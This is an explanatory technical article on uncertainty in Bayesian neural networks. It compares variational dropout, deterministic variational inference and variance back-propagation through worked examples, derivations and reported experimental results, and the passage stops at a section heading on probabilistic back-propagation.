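# Uncertainty in Stochastic Neural Networks: Variational Dropout, Deterministic Variational Inference and Variance Back-Propagation Compared

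## What problem do the three methods solve?

A neural network turns an input into a prediction through layers of weighted sums, each followed by a simple nonlinear function. Ordinary training finds a single value for each weight, so the network gives one answer per input and no indication of how reliable it is. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead. Different weights that fit the data about equally well can produce different predictions for a new input, and the spread of those predictions measures the model's uncertainty.

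Averaging exactly over all plausible weights is impossible in a network of useful size. Variational dropout, deterministic variational inference (DVI) and variance back-propagation (VBP) approximate this average. Each fits a simple distribution to the weights by maximising the same kind of objective. They differ in how they evaluate one term of that objective. Variational dropout estimates it by drawing random noise, while DVI and VBP compute it from formulas.

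### A network with a single weight

Suppose someone measures a quantity y at x = 1, 2 and 3 and gets 1.2, 1.9 and 3.2. The smallest possible network for these data, f(x) = wx, has one weight and no nonlinearity. Assume the measurements scatter around the true line with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.5. The precision β of the noise is one divided by its variance, so here β = 4.

Bayesian inference starts from a *prior*, a distribution that expresses what the modeller assumes about the weight before seeing any data. Take a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. The *likelihood* p(D | w) is the probability density of the data D if the weight were w. Bayes' rule combines the two into the *posterior*, the distribution of the weight given the data:

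$$p(w\mid D)=\frac{p(D\mid w)\,p(w)}{p(D)},\qquad p(D)=\int p(D\mid w)\,p(w)\,dw .$$

For this toy model the integral has an exact answer, and the posterior is again Gaussian. Its precision is 57, the sum of 1 from the prior and β(1² + 2² + 3²) = 56 from the data. Its mean is 1.02 and its standard deviation is 0.13.

A prediction's variance now has two sources, the uncertain weight and the measurement noise. At x = 2, the weight contributes 2²/57, or about 0.07, and the noise contributes 0.25. At x = 10, far outside the data, the weight's contribution rises to about 1.75, while the noise still contributes 0.25.

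*Epistemic* uncertainty is the spread that comes from not knowing the right weight, and *aleatoric* uncertainty is the noise that no choice of weight could remove. Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, add the two as above, so that the predictive variance is the noise variance plus the variance of the network's output across weights. Repeating every measurement ten times raises the posterior precision to 561 and lowers the epistemic part at x = 2 to 0.007, but leaves the aleatoric part at 0.25. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, gives the everyday example of measuring a table with a ruler, where each new reading is as noisy as the last.

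Epistemic uncertainty, which Kendall and Gal describe as the kind that enough data will explain away, shrinks only with the right data. A thousand measurements at x = 0 would leave the distribution of w unchanged from the prior, because wx is zero there for every w, whereas a single measurement at x = 3 would narrow it. Young (2026) uses this sort of case in a proof in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*. A hidden coin flip fixes the label at one input but has no effect on the labels at the other input, where all the training data lie, so more data from the same source never help. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) points out that the border between the two kinds of uncertainty can also depend on the model. If part of the scatter in y came from an unrecorded temperature, that part would no longer count as noise in a richer model that included temperature.

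The noise in the example is *homoscedastic*, meaning it has the same size everywhere. *Heteroscedastic* noise varies with the input. Kendall and Gal give the case of judging depth from a photograph: a richly textured scene with strong vanishing lines should allow a confident estimate, but a blank wall should not. A network can represent this with a second output that predicts the log of the noise variance. *Deterministic Variational Inference for Robust Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wu, Nowozin and colleagues, 2018), which introduced DVI, does this. *Sampling-Free Variational Inference of Bayesian Neural Networks by Variance Backpropagation* (Haußmann, Hamprecht and Kandemir, 2018), which introduced VBP, uses one β for all inputs, as does the derivation below.

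### Why the posterior needs an approximation

The network can also have a hidden layer of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU computes max(0, u), which passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones with zero. With one hidden unit, the network is f(x) = v · max(0, wx). Doubling w and halving v leaves every prediction unchanged, so the settings that fit the data lie along a curve instead of around a point. With more hidden units, swapping two units together with their weights also gives the same function, so each setting has copies. A layer of 50 units, the size Haußmann and colleagues used in most of their regression tests, has 50! orderings, about 3 × 10⁶⁴.

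*On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks* (Rügamer, 2026) shows that, because of this redundancy, the weights can remain uncertain even with unlimited data, after the function and the epistemic spread of its predictions have settled.

It also prevents an exact calculation, because the integral for p(D) now runs over every weight and has no closed form. Approximating the integral on a grid is infeasible too. A network with 13 inputs, 50 hidden units and one output has 700 weights, leaving biases aside, so a grid with only ten values per weight would have 10⁷⁰⁰ points. *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) gives the same two reasons for approximating: the very large number of dimensions and a posterior that often has many separate peaks.

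*Variational inference* swaps the integral for a search. The modeller picks a family of simple distributions q and looks for the member closest to the posterior. The usual family is the *mean-field Gaussian posterior*, in which every weight is an independent Gaussian with its own mean and variance:

$$q(w)=\prod_i \mathcal N(w_i\mid \mu_i,\sigma_i^2).$$

For 700 weights, that makes 1,400 numbers to learn, whereas a Gaussian with all correlations would need 700 means and 245,350 variances and covariances. But weights in a network are strongly correlated (v and w above are an example), and a product of independent Gaussians cannot represent that, as Goan and Fookes (2020) stress in *Bayesian Neural Networks*. Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026), in *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance*, found that in Bayesian linear regression this approximation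 overstates the predictive variance on average for inputs like the training data, even though it understates the variance of the weights.

"Closest" here means having the smallest Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of mismatch that is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The divergence from q to the posterior contains the very quantity nobody can compute, but Bayes' rule allows a rearrangement:

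$$\log p(D)=\underbrace{\mathbb E_q[\log p(D\mid w)]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q(w)\,\|\,p(w)\big)}_{\text{ELBO}}+\mathrm{KL}\big(q(w)\,\|\,p(w\mid D)\big).$$

The left side does not depend on q, so raising the sum of the first two terms on the right must lower the last one by the same amount. The last term is never negative, so the first two together give a lower bound on the left side. Statisticians call p(D) the evidence, and this bound the *evidence lower bound*, or ELBO. Its second part, the divergence from the prior, is an elementary function of the μ's and σ's when the prior is Gaussian too. The only difficult part is the first, the expected log-likelihood of the data, or *data-fit term*.

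### Squared error plus variance

For one data point (x, y) with Gaussian noise of precision β, the log-likelihood is −(β/2)(y − f(x; w))² plus a constant that does not involve the weights. Let m be the mean and s² the variance of the output f(x; w) when the weights come from q. Write the error as (y − m) − (f − m), square it and take the average over q. The cross term vanishes, since f − m averages to zero, and what remains is

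$$\mathbb E_q[\log p(y\mid x,w)]=-\frac{\beta}{2}\Big[(y-m)^2+s^2\Big]+\text{constant}.$$

Haußmann and colleagues build VBP on this identity, but it holds for any network and any q for which m and s² exist. The weights affect the data-fit term for a point only through m and s², however many weights there are. With y = 2, m = 1.5, s² = 0.25 and β = 4, the term is −2 × (0.25 + 0.25) = −1. Half of that loss comes from the difference between the average prediction and the target, and half from the spread of the predictions around their average.

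So the variance counts against the fit. If the data-fit term were the whole objective, training would favour shrinking the σ's to zero and would return an ordinary network. The divergence from the prior prevents this, because it contains −log σ for each weight, which grows without limit as σ approaches zero. In the single-weight example the balance lands in exactly the right place. There m = μx and s² = σ²x², and the part of the ELBO that depends on σ is

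$$\tfrac12\log\sigma^2-\tfrac12\,\sigma^2\Big(1+\beta\sum_n x_n^2\Big)=\tfrac12\log\sigma^2-\tfrac{57}{2}\,\sigma^2 .$$

It peaks at σ² = 1/57, the posterior variance that Bayes' rule gave. If a method underestimates s², it penalizes spread too little, and training will tend to leave the weights too uncertain.

The identity applies to regression with constant noise. For heteroscedastic noise, Wu and colleagues derive a longer closed form that also involves the covariance between the two outputs. Classification has no exact equivalent, so DVI and VBP use an approximation based on the means and variances of the outputs. All three cases require computing these means and variances.

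### Where exact calculation stops

In the network with one weight, m and s² took one line of algebra. That algebra doesn't work with a nonlinearity, because the average of a function is generally different from the function of the average. Suppose the weighted sum entering a ReLU is −1 or +1 with equal probability. Its average is 0, so passing the average through the ReLU gives 0. But the ReLU's actual output is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so its true average is 0.5.

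The mean and variance of the first hidden layer's outputs can be computed exactly. For a fixed input, the weighted sums entering that layer (the *pre-activations*) are sums of independent Gaussians and so are Gaussian themselves, and the mean and variance of a ReLU applied to a Gaussian have known formulas. The ReLU's output is not Gaussian, since it has a lump of probability at exactly zero and a cut-off bell curve to the right of it. A second hidden layer multiplies these outputs by random weights and adds them up. Its units also share the same inputs, which makes them dependent on one another. Computing the exact average output of the next ReLU requires the full distribution of that sum, which has no convenient formula, and the problem gets worse with every further layer.

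Sampling avoids the whole problem. In the plain version, which Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues (2015), in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, call Bayes by Backprop, each training step goes like this:

1. Draw a standard Gaussian number ε for every weight.
2. Set each weight to μ + σε.
3. Run the network with these weights as if it were an ordinary one, and compute the log-likelihood together with the terms for the prior and for q.
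4. Use ordinary backpropagation to find the gradient, and update μ and σ.

The procedure works for any nonlinearity, and its gradients are unbiased, meaning they are right on average. The squared error of a random draw is (y − m)² + s² on average, so the procedure accounts for both m and s² without calculating them separately.

The price is noise. An average over S draws has a standard error that shrinks only with the square root of S, so halving it takes four times as many passes through the network. Larger batches of data do not solve this either. Kingma, Salimans and Welling (2015), in *Variational Dropout and the Local Reparameterization Trick*, work out why. Let Lᵢ be the log-likelihood of one point in a batch of M, drawn from N training points. The variance of the estimated data-fit term is

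$$N^2\left(\frac{1}{M}\,\mathrm{Var}[L_i]+\frac{M-1}{M}\,\mathrm{Cov}[L_i,L_j]\right).$$

If all points in the batch share one draw of the weights, an unlucky draw worsens the fit to many of them at once, so the covariance between points is positive. The part of the total variance that comes from individual points shrinks as the batch grows, but the part that comes from this covariance does not. If the covariance is a tenth of the variance of a single point, increasing the batch from 100 points to 1,000 lowers the total by only about 7 per cent and takes ten times the computation.

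This is a serious handicap in practice. Goan and Fookes attribute the inadequate performance of early sampling-based methods on deeper networks to the large variance of their gradients. Valdenegro-Toro warns that Bayes by Backprop takes several times as many passes over the training data as usual, and that the loss can diverge to infinity on large models. Prediction also takes more computation, because it requires averaging over several draws. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) reports significant overhead in both training and prediction.

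### Three ways to get the mean and the variance

Geoffrey Hinton and Drew van Camp applied variational inference to neural networks in 1993, using exact formulas that covered networks with a single hidden layer. Alex Graves extended the approach to deeper networks in 2011 by approximating the expectations numerically, and Bayes by Backprop followed in 2015. The three methods compared here address the noise that sampling introduced.

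Variational dropout (Kingma et al., 2015) still uses sampling, but it draws the noise separately for each data point, at the pre-activations instead of the weights. The random outputs still reflect the mean and variance, with much less noise in the gradients. DVI (Wu et al., first posted in 2018 and presented at ICLR in 2019) treats the pre-activations of every layer as Gaussian and calculates their means and covariances from those of the layer before. VBP (Haußmann et al., first posted in 2018 and revised in 2019) splits each ReLU into a linear part and an on/off gate. It then computes the mean in one pass with average weights and gates, and the variance with a recursion through the layers.

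## How does variational dropout work, and is it Bayesian?

Variational dropout is named after dropout, which Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues introduced in 2012 to keep networks from memorising their training data. At every training step, dropout sets a random selection of a layer's inputs to zero and scales up the rest, so that the output cannot depend too heavily on any one input. This procedure does not appear Bayesian. The user normally picks the *dropout rate*, the probability p of zeroing an input, by trial and error.

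### From dropped inputs to random weights

In effect, dropout multiplies each input by a random number ξ, which is 0 with probability p and 1/(1 − p) otherwise. This number has mean 1 and variance p/(1 − p). Nitish Srivastava and colleagues found in 2014 that Gaussian noise with the same mean and variance works as well or better. *Gaussian dropout* therefore multiplies the inputs by draws from

$$\xi\sim\mathcal N(1,\alpha),\qquad \alpha=\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

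A dropout rate of 0.2 corresponds to α = 0.25, and a rate of 0.5 to α = 1.

A unit with inputs 1 and 2 and weights 3 and −1 has a pre-activation of 3 − 2 = 1 without noise. Binary dropout with p = 0.2 produces 1.25 if both inputs survive, 3.75 if only the first does, −2.5 if only the second does, and 0 if neither does. Weighted by their probabilities, these four values have mean 1 and variance 3.25. Gaussian dropout with α = 0.25 produces a normal distribution with the same mean and the same variance, 0.25 × (1² × 3² + 2² × 1²) = 3.25.

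With hundreds of inputs, even binary dropout noise yields a nearly Gaussian sum, by the central limit theorem. Wang and Manning (2013), in *Fast dropout training*, used this to avoid drawing noise for every input. They computed the mean and variance of the sum, then either sampled from the matching Gaussian or integrated over it. They report an order-of-magnitude speedup, though Duvenaud (2013) writes in *ICML Highlight* that it holds "under certain conditions".

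The step to Bayesian inference is a matter of regrouping. An input a, multiplied by noise ξ and then by a weight θ, gives the same result as a clean input a multiplied by a random weight w = θξ. If ξ has the distribution N(1, α), then

$$w\sim\mathcal N(\theta,\ \alpha\theta^2).$$

This is a Gaussian with a separate mean for each weight, as in the mean-field posterior, but its standard deviation is always √α times the absolute value of the mean. Training with Gaussian dropout therefore samples from a distribution over weights.

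Noise on an input multiplies all the weights leaving that input by the same factor, because the input feeds every unit in the next layer. Independent noise on every weight gives each pre-activation the same mean and variance as shared noise does, but removes the dependence between units. Kingma and colleagues developed both versions, calling shared noise type A and independent noise type B. The method compared with DVI and VBP derives from type B.

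### Sampling pre-activations instead of weights

Bayes by Backprop draws one set of weights for a whole batch, and the resulting covariance between examples keeps the noise in the gradient from falling below a certain level. Drawing separate weights for each example would remove the covariance, but a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 units would then need a million random numbers per example. The computer would also have to replace one large matrix product, which graphics processors handle efficiently, with many small ones.

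The *local reparameterisation trick* of Kingma and colleagues gets the same benefit cheaply. The weights affect the rest of the network only through the pre-activations, so it is enough to sample those. Let example m have inputs a_mi to the layer, and let the weight from input i to unit j have mean μ_ij and variance σ_ij². The pre-activation b_mj is a weighted sum of independent Gaussians, so

$$b_{mj}\sim\mathcal N(\gamma_{mj},\delta_{mj}),\qquad \gamma_{mj}=\sum_i a_{mi}\,\mu_{ij},\qquad \delta_{mj}=\sum_i a_{mi}^2\,\sigma_{ij}^2 .$$

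Each layer then involves four steps:

1. Multiply the inputs by the weight means to get every γ.
2. Multiply the squared inputs by the weight variances to get every δ.
3. Draw one standard Gaussian number ζ per unit and example, and set b = γ + √δ ζ.
4. Apply the ReLU and use the results as inputs to the next layer.

The layer now needs 1,000 random numbers per example instead of a million. Using a Gaussian in every layer introduces no approximation, because each layer's inputs are already fixed when it computes its weighted sums, and given those inputs the sums are exactly Gaussian. The output for any single example therefore has the same distribution as if the weights had been sampled.

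The disturbances to different examples, however, are now independent, whereas a shared draw of weights gives two similar photographs similar disturbances. The estimate of the data-fit term is still right on average, because the term is a sum over examples and the average of a sum does not depend on how its parts are related. But the estimate's variance no longer includes covariance between examples, so it is inversely proportional to the batch size. In the earlier numerical example, raising the batch from 100 to 1,000 now lowers the variance by 90 per cent instead of 7.

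The trick also helps with a batch of one. To learn a weight's variance, training has to find out how the noise in that weight affects the loss. The two ways of sampling give different estimates of this gradient:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial b_{mj}}\cdot\frac{\varepsilon_{ij}\,a_{mi}}{2\sigma_{ij}}\quad\text{(weights)},\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b_{mj}}\cdot\frac{\zeta_{mj}\,a_{mi}^2}{2\sqrt{\delta_{mj}}}\quad\text{(pre-activations)}.$$

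Both gradient estimates are correct on average. But when 1,000 separate ε's feed a single pre-activation b, each one has only a small effect on it. The value of b determines ζ completely but leaves each ε largely undetermined, and that remaining randomness adds to the variance of the gradient.

Kingma and colleagues measured both effects in a network with three hidden layers, trained on the MNIST handwritten digits in batches of 1,000 images. They compared the average variance of the gradient estimate early in training, at 3 per cent test error, and late in training, at 1.3 per cent.

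| How the noise enters | Top layer, 10 epochs | Top layer, 100 epochs | Bottom layer, 10 epochs | Bottom layer, 100 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled pre-activations | 7,800 | 1,200 | 190 | 110 |
| Separate weights per example | 14,000 | 2,600 | 430 | 250 |
| One set of weights per batch | 49,000 | 4,300 | 850 | 330 |
| No dropout noise | 2,800 | 59 | 130 | 9 |

Sampling the pre-activations cuts the gradient variance by a factor of three to six compared with sampling one set of weights per batch. About a factor of two of that comes from using fewer random numbers. The last row shows that, late in training, the top layer's gradient is still about 20 times as variable as it would be if the choice of batch were the only source of randomness. DVI and VBP aim to reduce this remaining noise.

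The same experiments produced an often-quoted speedup of more than 200 times, from 1,635 seconds per pass over the data to 7.4. The baseline was the version that draws separate weights for every example, which nobody would use in practice. Bayes by Backprop takes much less computation because it draws weights only once per batch, so the figure doesn't measure the advantage over it.

### A prior derived from dropout

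So far α has been fixed. Learning it from the data requires a complete ELBO, and therefore a prior. Kingma and colleagues found one by working backwards from ordinary Gaussian dropout, which adjusts the θ's only to maximise the expected log-likelihood. For the ELBO to give the same θ's at a fixed α, its other term, the divergence from the prior, must not depend on θ.

Write a random weight as w = θε, with ε drawn from N(1, α). The divergence is the average of log q(w) minus the average of log p(w). For the Gaussian q, the first average is −½ log(2πeα) − log|θ|. If the prior has the form p(w) = C/|w|, the second is log C − log|θ| − E[log|ε|]. The subtraction cancels log|θ| and leaves

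$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\mathbb E\big[\log|\varepsilon|\big]-\tfrac12\log(2\pi e\,\alpha)-\log C,$$

which depends only on α. Kingma and colleagues also show that no other prior produces this cancellation.

A density proportional to 1/|w| is called the *log-uniform prior* because it spreads log|w| evenly. It gives the range from 0.001 to 0.01 the same probability as the range from 1 to 10. Kingma and colleagues connect it with the way computers store numbers, as a few significant digits and an exponent. In their interpretation, the divergence penalizes each significant digit that the network keeps in a weight.

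The penalty falls as α rises, but the fit to the data usually gets worse, so training settles on an α that balances the two. Each layer, unit or weight can have its own α. In 2015, however, Kingma and colleagues had to cap α at 1, a dropout rate of one half, because larger values led into local optima where the gradients were too noisy for training to escape.

Within that limit, networks with learned rates did at least as well as networks with fixed rates on MNIST and on the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10. The difference was largest in small networks, which often could not fit even the training data well with standard dropout. The learned rates were also much lower in small networks than in large ones. Type A noise with the divergence divided by 3 gave the lowest errors. Apart from an overall scale, dividing the divergence by 3 is the same as counting every training example three times.

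### Letting the dropout rate grow without limit

A weight with a very large α is almost pure noise, and a network could do without it. *Variational Dropout Sparsifies Deep Neural Networks* (Molchanov, Ashukha and Vetrov, 2017) removes the upper limit on α to find such weights and delete them.

The obstacle was the variance of the gradient, which Molchanov and colleagues traced to how the formula for a random weight was written. In the form w = θ(1 + √α ε), a small change in θ is multiplied by 1 + √α ε to give the change in w. At α = 100, this factor has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 10. They instead made σ² = αθ² a separate parameter and wrote w = θ + σε. The weight keeps the same distribution, but a change in θ now changes w by the same amount, without noise. They combined this *additive* form with local reparameterisation and gave every weight its own α.

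They also needed a formula for the divergence that holds at every α, since the 2015 approximation works only up to 1. Theirs is

$$\mathrm{KL}\approx\tfrac12\log\!\big(1+\alpha^{-1}\big)+k_1\big[1-s(k_2+k_3\log\alpha)\big],$$

where s is the logistic function, the constants are k₁ = 0.636, k₂ = 1.873 and k₃ = 1.487, and the divergence tends to zero as α goes to infinity. A weight with a standard deviation of a tenth of its mean has α = 0.01 and incurs a charge of about 2.9. If it does not raise the total log-likelihood of the training data by at least that much, the ELBO is higher without it.

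As α grows very large, a weight's distribution contracts to a spike at zero rather than spreading out. The standard deviation is √α times the size of the mean, but the mean shrinks faster than √α grows, so both go to zero. Molchanov and colleagues show this exactly for linear regression. With one weight and a fixed α, the best mean is the ordinary least-squares estimate divided by 1 + α. For the three measurements in the earlier example, the least-squares estimate is 1.04. At α = 20 the mean falls to 0.05 and the standard deviation to 0.22, and at α = 1,000 they are 0.001 and 0.03.

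In their networks, Molchanov and colleagues set every weight with log α above 3 to zero at test time, which corresponds to a dropout rate above 0.95. The results were striking:

| Network and data | Error before | Error after | Reduction in non-zero weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-300-100 (fully connected), MNIST | 1.64% | 1.92% | 68-fold |
| LeNet-5 (convolutional), MNIST | 0.80% | 0.75% | 280-fold |
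| VGG-like (15 layers), CIFAR-10 | 7.3% | 7.3% | 48-fold |

Across different widths of the VGG-like network, the reduction in the number of weights exceeded 65-fold on CIFAR-10 with no loss of accuracy, and reached 41-fold on CIFAR-100 with a moderate loss. The file shrinks by less because it also has to record where the remaining weights belong, and scattered zeros do not by themselves make a network faster.

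When training started from random initial weights, it deleted many weights before they had learned anything useful, and the larger networks underfit. Molchanov and colleagues therefore started from conventionally trained networks, or used a warm-up that leaves the divergence term out of the objective for the first epochs and then gradually raises it to full strength. They also trained on images with random labels, which a network with ordinary dropout can memorise. With variational dropout, training deleted every weight, and the network made the same prediction for every image. When they started from a network that had already memorised the labels, it still predicted them after fine-tuning, but its ELBO was lower than that of the network with no weights left.

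Local reparameterisation is no longer exact for convolutional layers. A convolution applies the same few weights at every position in an image, so sampling the weights would produce noise that is correlated across positions. Molchanov and colleagues' formula keeps the variance at each position but draws the noise independently.

### The posterior that does not exist

Training with the variational dropout objective identifies the few useful weights in a network and prevents the network from memorising meaningless data. *Variational Gaussian Dropout is not Bayesian* (Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani, 2017) showed that Bayesian reasoning cannot explain these results, because with the log-uniform prior there is generally no posterior to approximate.

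The trouble starts with the constant C. The area under 1/|w| is infinite, both next to zero and far out in the tails, so no value of C makes the total probability equal to 1. Statisticians call such a prior *improper*. This need not be fatal. For Gaussian measurements with unknown mean and variance, a common improper prior leads to a perfectly good posterior, because the likelihood falls off fast enough to make the product integrable. What matters is whether p(D), the normalising integral in Bayes' rule, is finite. In a neural network it is not, for the following reason. Setting one weight to zero removes a connection, but the network still gives the data some positive likelihood. Since the likelihood changes continuously, it stays above some positive number r for all values of that weight within a small distance d of zero. The integral is therefore at least

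$$r\int_{-d}^{d}\frac{C}{|w|}\,dw=\infty .$$

The argument requires only that the likelihood be continuous and positive at zero for at least one weight. Standard networks with ReLUs and Gaussian or categorical outputs meet this condition.

The simplest example is logistic regression with one weight w and one observation, x = 1 with label 1. The probability of label 1 at input x is 1/(1 + e^(−xw)), so the likelihood is one half at w = 0 and higher for positive w. The integral of the likelihood times the prior C/|w| from w = 0.001 to w = 1 is therefore at least (C/2) log 1,000, or about 3.5C. The interval from one millionth to one thousandth adds at least as much, as does each further factor of 1,000 toward zero, so the integral diverges near zero. It also diverges for large positive w, because the likelihood stays above 0.73 however far w rises beyond 1, and each further factor of 1,000 adds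 at least 5C.

Kirill Neklyudov and colleagues proposed cutting the prior off, so that |w| must lie between two limits. That makes it proper, but then the answer depends on the cut-off. Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani (2018), in *Variational Bayesian dropout*, calculated the posterior for the same logistic example. If |w| ranges from 1/R to R, the posterior mean is very nearly

$$\frac{R-\log 4}{2\log R}.$$

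The posterior mean after one observation is about 23 for R = 2⁸ = 256 and about 134 for R = 2¹¹ = 2,048. Kingma and colleagues had associated these two ranges with single-precision and double-precision numbers. Single-precision numbers actually go up to about 3 × 10³⁸, which would put the mean above 10³⁶. By widening the two limits of the prior at different speeds, Hron and colleagues could make the mean converge to zero, to any positive number or to infinity. Anyone using the truncated prior would therefore have to defend a particular cut-off as a real assumption about the weights.

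This failure undermines the justification for maximizing the ELBO. Raising the ELBO brings q closer to the posterior only because the ELBO and the divergence between q and the posterior add up to the log evidence, which is a finite constant. Here the evidence is infinite and there is no posterior, so this reasoning fails, and the widths of the weight distributions no longer approximate uncertainty about the weights.

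The algorithm still works well because training maximises a sensible compromise between fit and a penalty on weights that are large relative to their noise. The penalty is the divergence between the Gaussian q and the log-uniform prior, for which Hron and colleagues found an exact expression, up to a constant. It depends only on u = μ²/(2σ²), which equals 1/(2α), and increases smoothly from its minimum at u = 0. The infinities of the posterior do not appear in it. Hron and colleagues compare this with the lasso, a regression method that penalises the absolute sizes of the coefficients and sets many of them to zero, and that can be justified without a posterior. On this reading, the strength of the penalty is a free choice, so dividing it by 3 needs no special justification.

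The 2017 version also questions whether the additive form changes only the noise in the gradient. In the original form, the standard deviation is proportional to the mean, so the penalty can approach its minimum only as α goes to infinity. In the additive form, a weight can have a mean of exactly zero and any standard deviation, so the penalty can reach its minimum. Hron and colleagues suggest that this and the better approximation of the divergence might be why the heavy pruning appeared only in 2017.

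### Noise confined to a line

A separate problem affects type A, where all the weights leaving an input share one noise factor. Suppose an input feeds two units through weights with means 1 and 2. The shared factor can produce (0.9, 1.8) or (1.1, 2.2), but never (0.9, 2.2). So q puts all its probability on a line in the plane, and that line has probability zero under any prior with an ordinary density over the plane. The KL divergence from q to such a prior is therefore undefined, because it requires q to give no probability to sets that have none under the prior.

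Hron and colleagues consider treating only the shared factors as random. That makes the inference valid, but then the θ's, which make up nearly all the parameters, have no prior to regularize them and may overfit.

Binary dropout has the same defect in a more extreme form. Under its q, the weights leaving an input are either all zero or all equal to their θ's, and a Gaussian prior gives any two points probability zero. Earlier work proposed either replacing each point with a narrow Gaussian or restricting both distributions to a fine grid. Hron and colleagues proved that both approaches lead to the same objective as the Gaussians' width or the grid spacing shrinks to zero, after subtracting a constant that grows to infinity. They named the result the *quasi-KL divergence*, which is the average under q of log(q/p), with both densities measured on the support of q.

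Hron and colleagues tested the quasi-KL divergence by using it to approximate a high-dimensional Gaussian with one confined to fewer dimensions. The best approximation kept the directions with the largest variance, as principal component analysis does. But the quasi-KL divergence does not provide a lower bound on the evidence, so choosing a prior by maximising the resulting objective can favour priors that happen to suit the crude approximation q. Hron and colleagues suspect that this is why users of dropout-based inference usually have to tune the prior on held-out data instead.

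### A hierarchical prior in reply

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Bayesian Dropout with a Hierarchical Prior*, tried to rescue the Bayesian reading by replacing the log-uniform prior with a proper one in two stages. Each weight has a Gaussian prior with mean zero and its own variance v, and v has a uniform prior between two limits. They approximate the posterior of v by a single best value. For q = N(θ, αθ²), the divergence from the Gaussian stage is

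$$\tfrac12\log\frac{v}{\alpha\theta^2}+\frac{\theta^2(1+\alpha)}{2v}-\tfrac12 .$$

The KL divergence is smallest at v = θ²(1 + α), where it equals ½ log(1 + 1/α). This again does not depend on θ, so at a fixed α the method agrees with Gaussian dropout. It also matches the first part of the penalty that Molchanov and colleagues had fitted by hand.

In Liu and colleagues' experiments, this version had lower errors than variational dropout. On MNIST, its error was 1.45 to 1.56 per cent, depending on width, against 1.62 to 1.69 for variational dropout. On CIFAR-10, the error of the widest network was 38.5 per cent against 42.6. In the fully connected LeNet, this version reduced the number of weights 81-fold, against 68-fold for variational dropout, and had a lower error. In the convolutional LeNet, the two were about even. The CIFAR-10 networks were weak compared with the VGG-like network, which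 had reached an error of 7.3 per cent.

Liu and colleagues credit the improvement to the proper prior. That is hard to accept as it stands, because training depends only on the shape of the penalty. Their penalty leaves out one bounded term from the penalty of Molchanov and colleagues. That term contributes at most 0.64 per weight, and it could have been dropped without a Bayesian argument.

The theory also has a gap, because a single value for v has probability zero under a uniform prior, which makes the divergence at this stage infinite. Liu and colleagues set it to a constant, the logarithm of the width of the interval. The quasi-KL formula gives that constant, but without the usual guarantee about the evidence. In practice, each weight's prior variance follows the fitted weight. Choosing a prior from the data in this way is called empirical Bayes. Molchanov and colleagues had considered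 it an advantage of their own method that it avoided empirical Bayes, because of the risk of overfitting.

### What "VarOut" means in the comparisons

There is a much simpler way out, which is to give up the exact match with Gaussian dropout and use an ordinary Gaussian prior. Haußmann and colleagues did this for the baseline they call VarOut. They started from the formulation of Molchanov and colleagues and replaced the log-uniform prior in order to avoid an improper posterior. With a Gaussian prior of mean zero and precision λ, the divergence for each weight is

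$$\tfrac12\big[\lambda(\mu^2+\sigma^2)-1-\log(\lambda\sigma^2)\big].$$

They set λ to 10 for regression and 100 for classification.

With the Gaussian prior, the divergence contains λμ², so it pulls the means towards zero, as weight decay does. It also penalises an unneeded weight for contracting to a spike. Under the log-uniform prior, shrinking σ adds nothing to the divergence once the mean is zero, but under the Gaussian prior the divergence grows as σ falls below 1/√λ, which is 0.32 in the regression tests and 0.10 in the classification tests. This removes the main incentive for extreme pruning, so the 68-fold and 280-fold reductions are not evidence about VarOut.

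The remaining method is mean-field Gaussian inference, with a free mean and variance for every weight and local reparameterisation to estimate the data-fit term. Training does not use the dropout rate, which only describes the result. In the one-weight example, the posterior has α = σ²/μ² = 0.017, equivalent to a dropout rate of about 1.6 per cent.

So VarOut is Bayesian in the same sense as VBP: its prior is proper, its posterior exists, and the main flaw in its approximation is that it assumes independent weights. In the classification tests of Haußmann and colleagues, VarOut, DVI and VBP share a prior and initial values, so their scores differ mostly because they evaluate the data-fit term differently.

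### Monte Carlo dropout is a different method

Many people use "Bayesian dropout" to mean Monte Carlo dropout, the method in Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani's *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (2015). It takes a network trained with ordinary dropout and leaves dropout on at prediction time. Each pass zeroes a different random set of units, and the user calculates the mean and spread of the predictions over a number of passes. Much of the method's appeal is that it requires no changes to the training code.

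*Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* justifies this by showing that the usual training objective approximately fits a deep Gaussian process, a model that stacks several layers of random functions. In Monte Carlo dropout, the distribution over weights has many peaks, one for each pattern of zeroed units, and strong correlations among weights that share a unit, whereas VarOut's has a single peak and no correlations. The singularity described above applies to Monte Carlo dropout but not to VarOut.

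The most important difference for predictions is that in Monte Carlo dropout the user sets the dropout rate before training. In the one-weight example, repeating every measurement ten times lowers the posterior's α from 0.017 to 0.0016, because the weight is now better known. A dropout rate fixed at 0.5 doesn't respond to the added data, so the weight still fluctuates as much relative to its size. The user can search for a better rate on held-out data, and a later variant called concrete dropout learns the rate during training.

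## How does deterministic variational inference replace sampling?

Deterministic variational inference passes means and covariances from layer to layer to get a Gaussian distribution over the network's outputs. It then uses a formula to compute the ELBO's data-fit term from that Gaussian, so the choice of training batch is the only source of noise in the gradient. Wu and colleagues combined this calculation with an automatic way of setting the prior, and their main experiments test the two together.

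### The predecessor: probabilistic back-propagation

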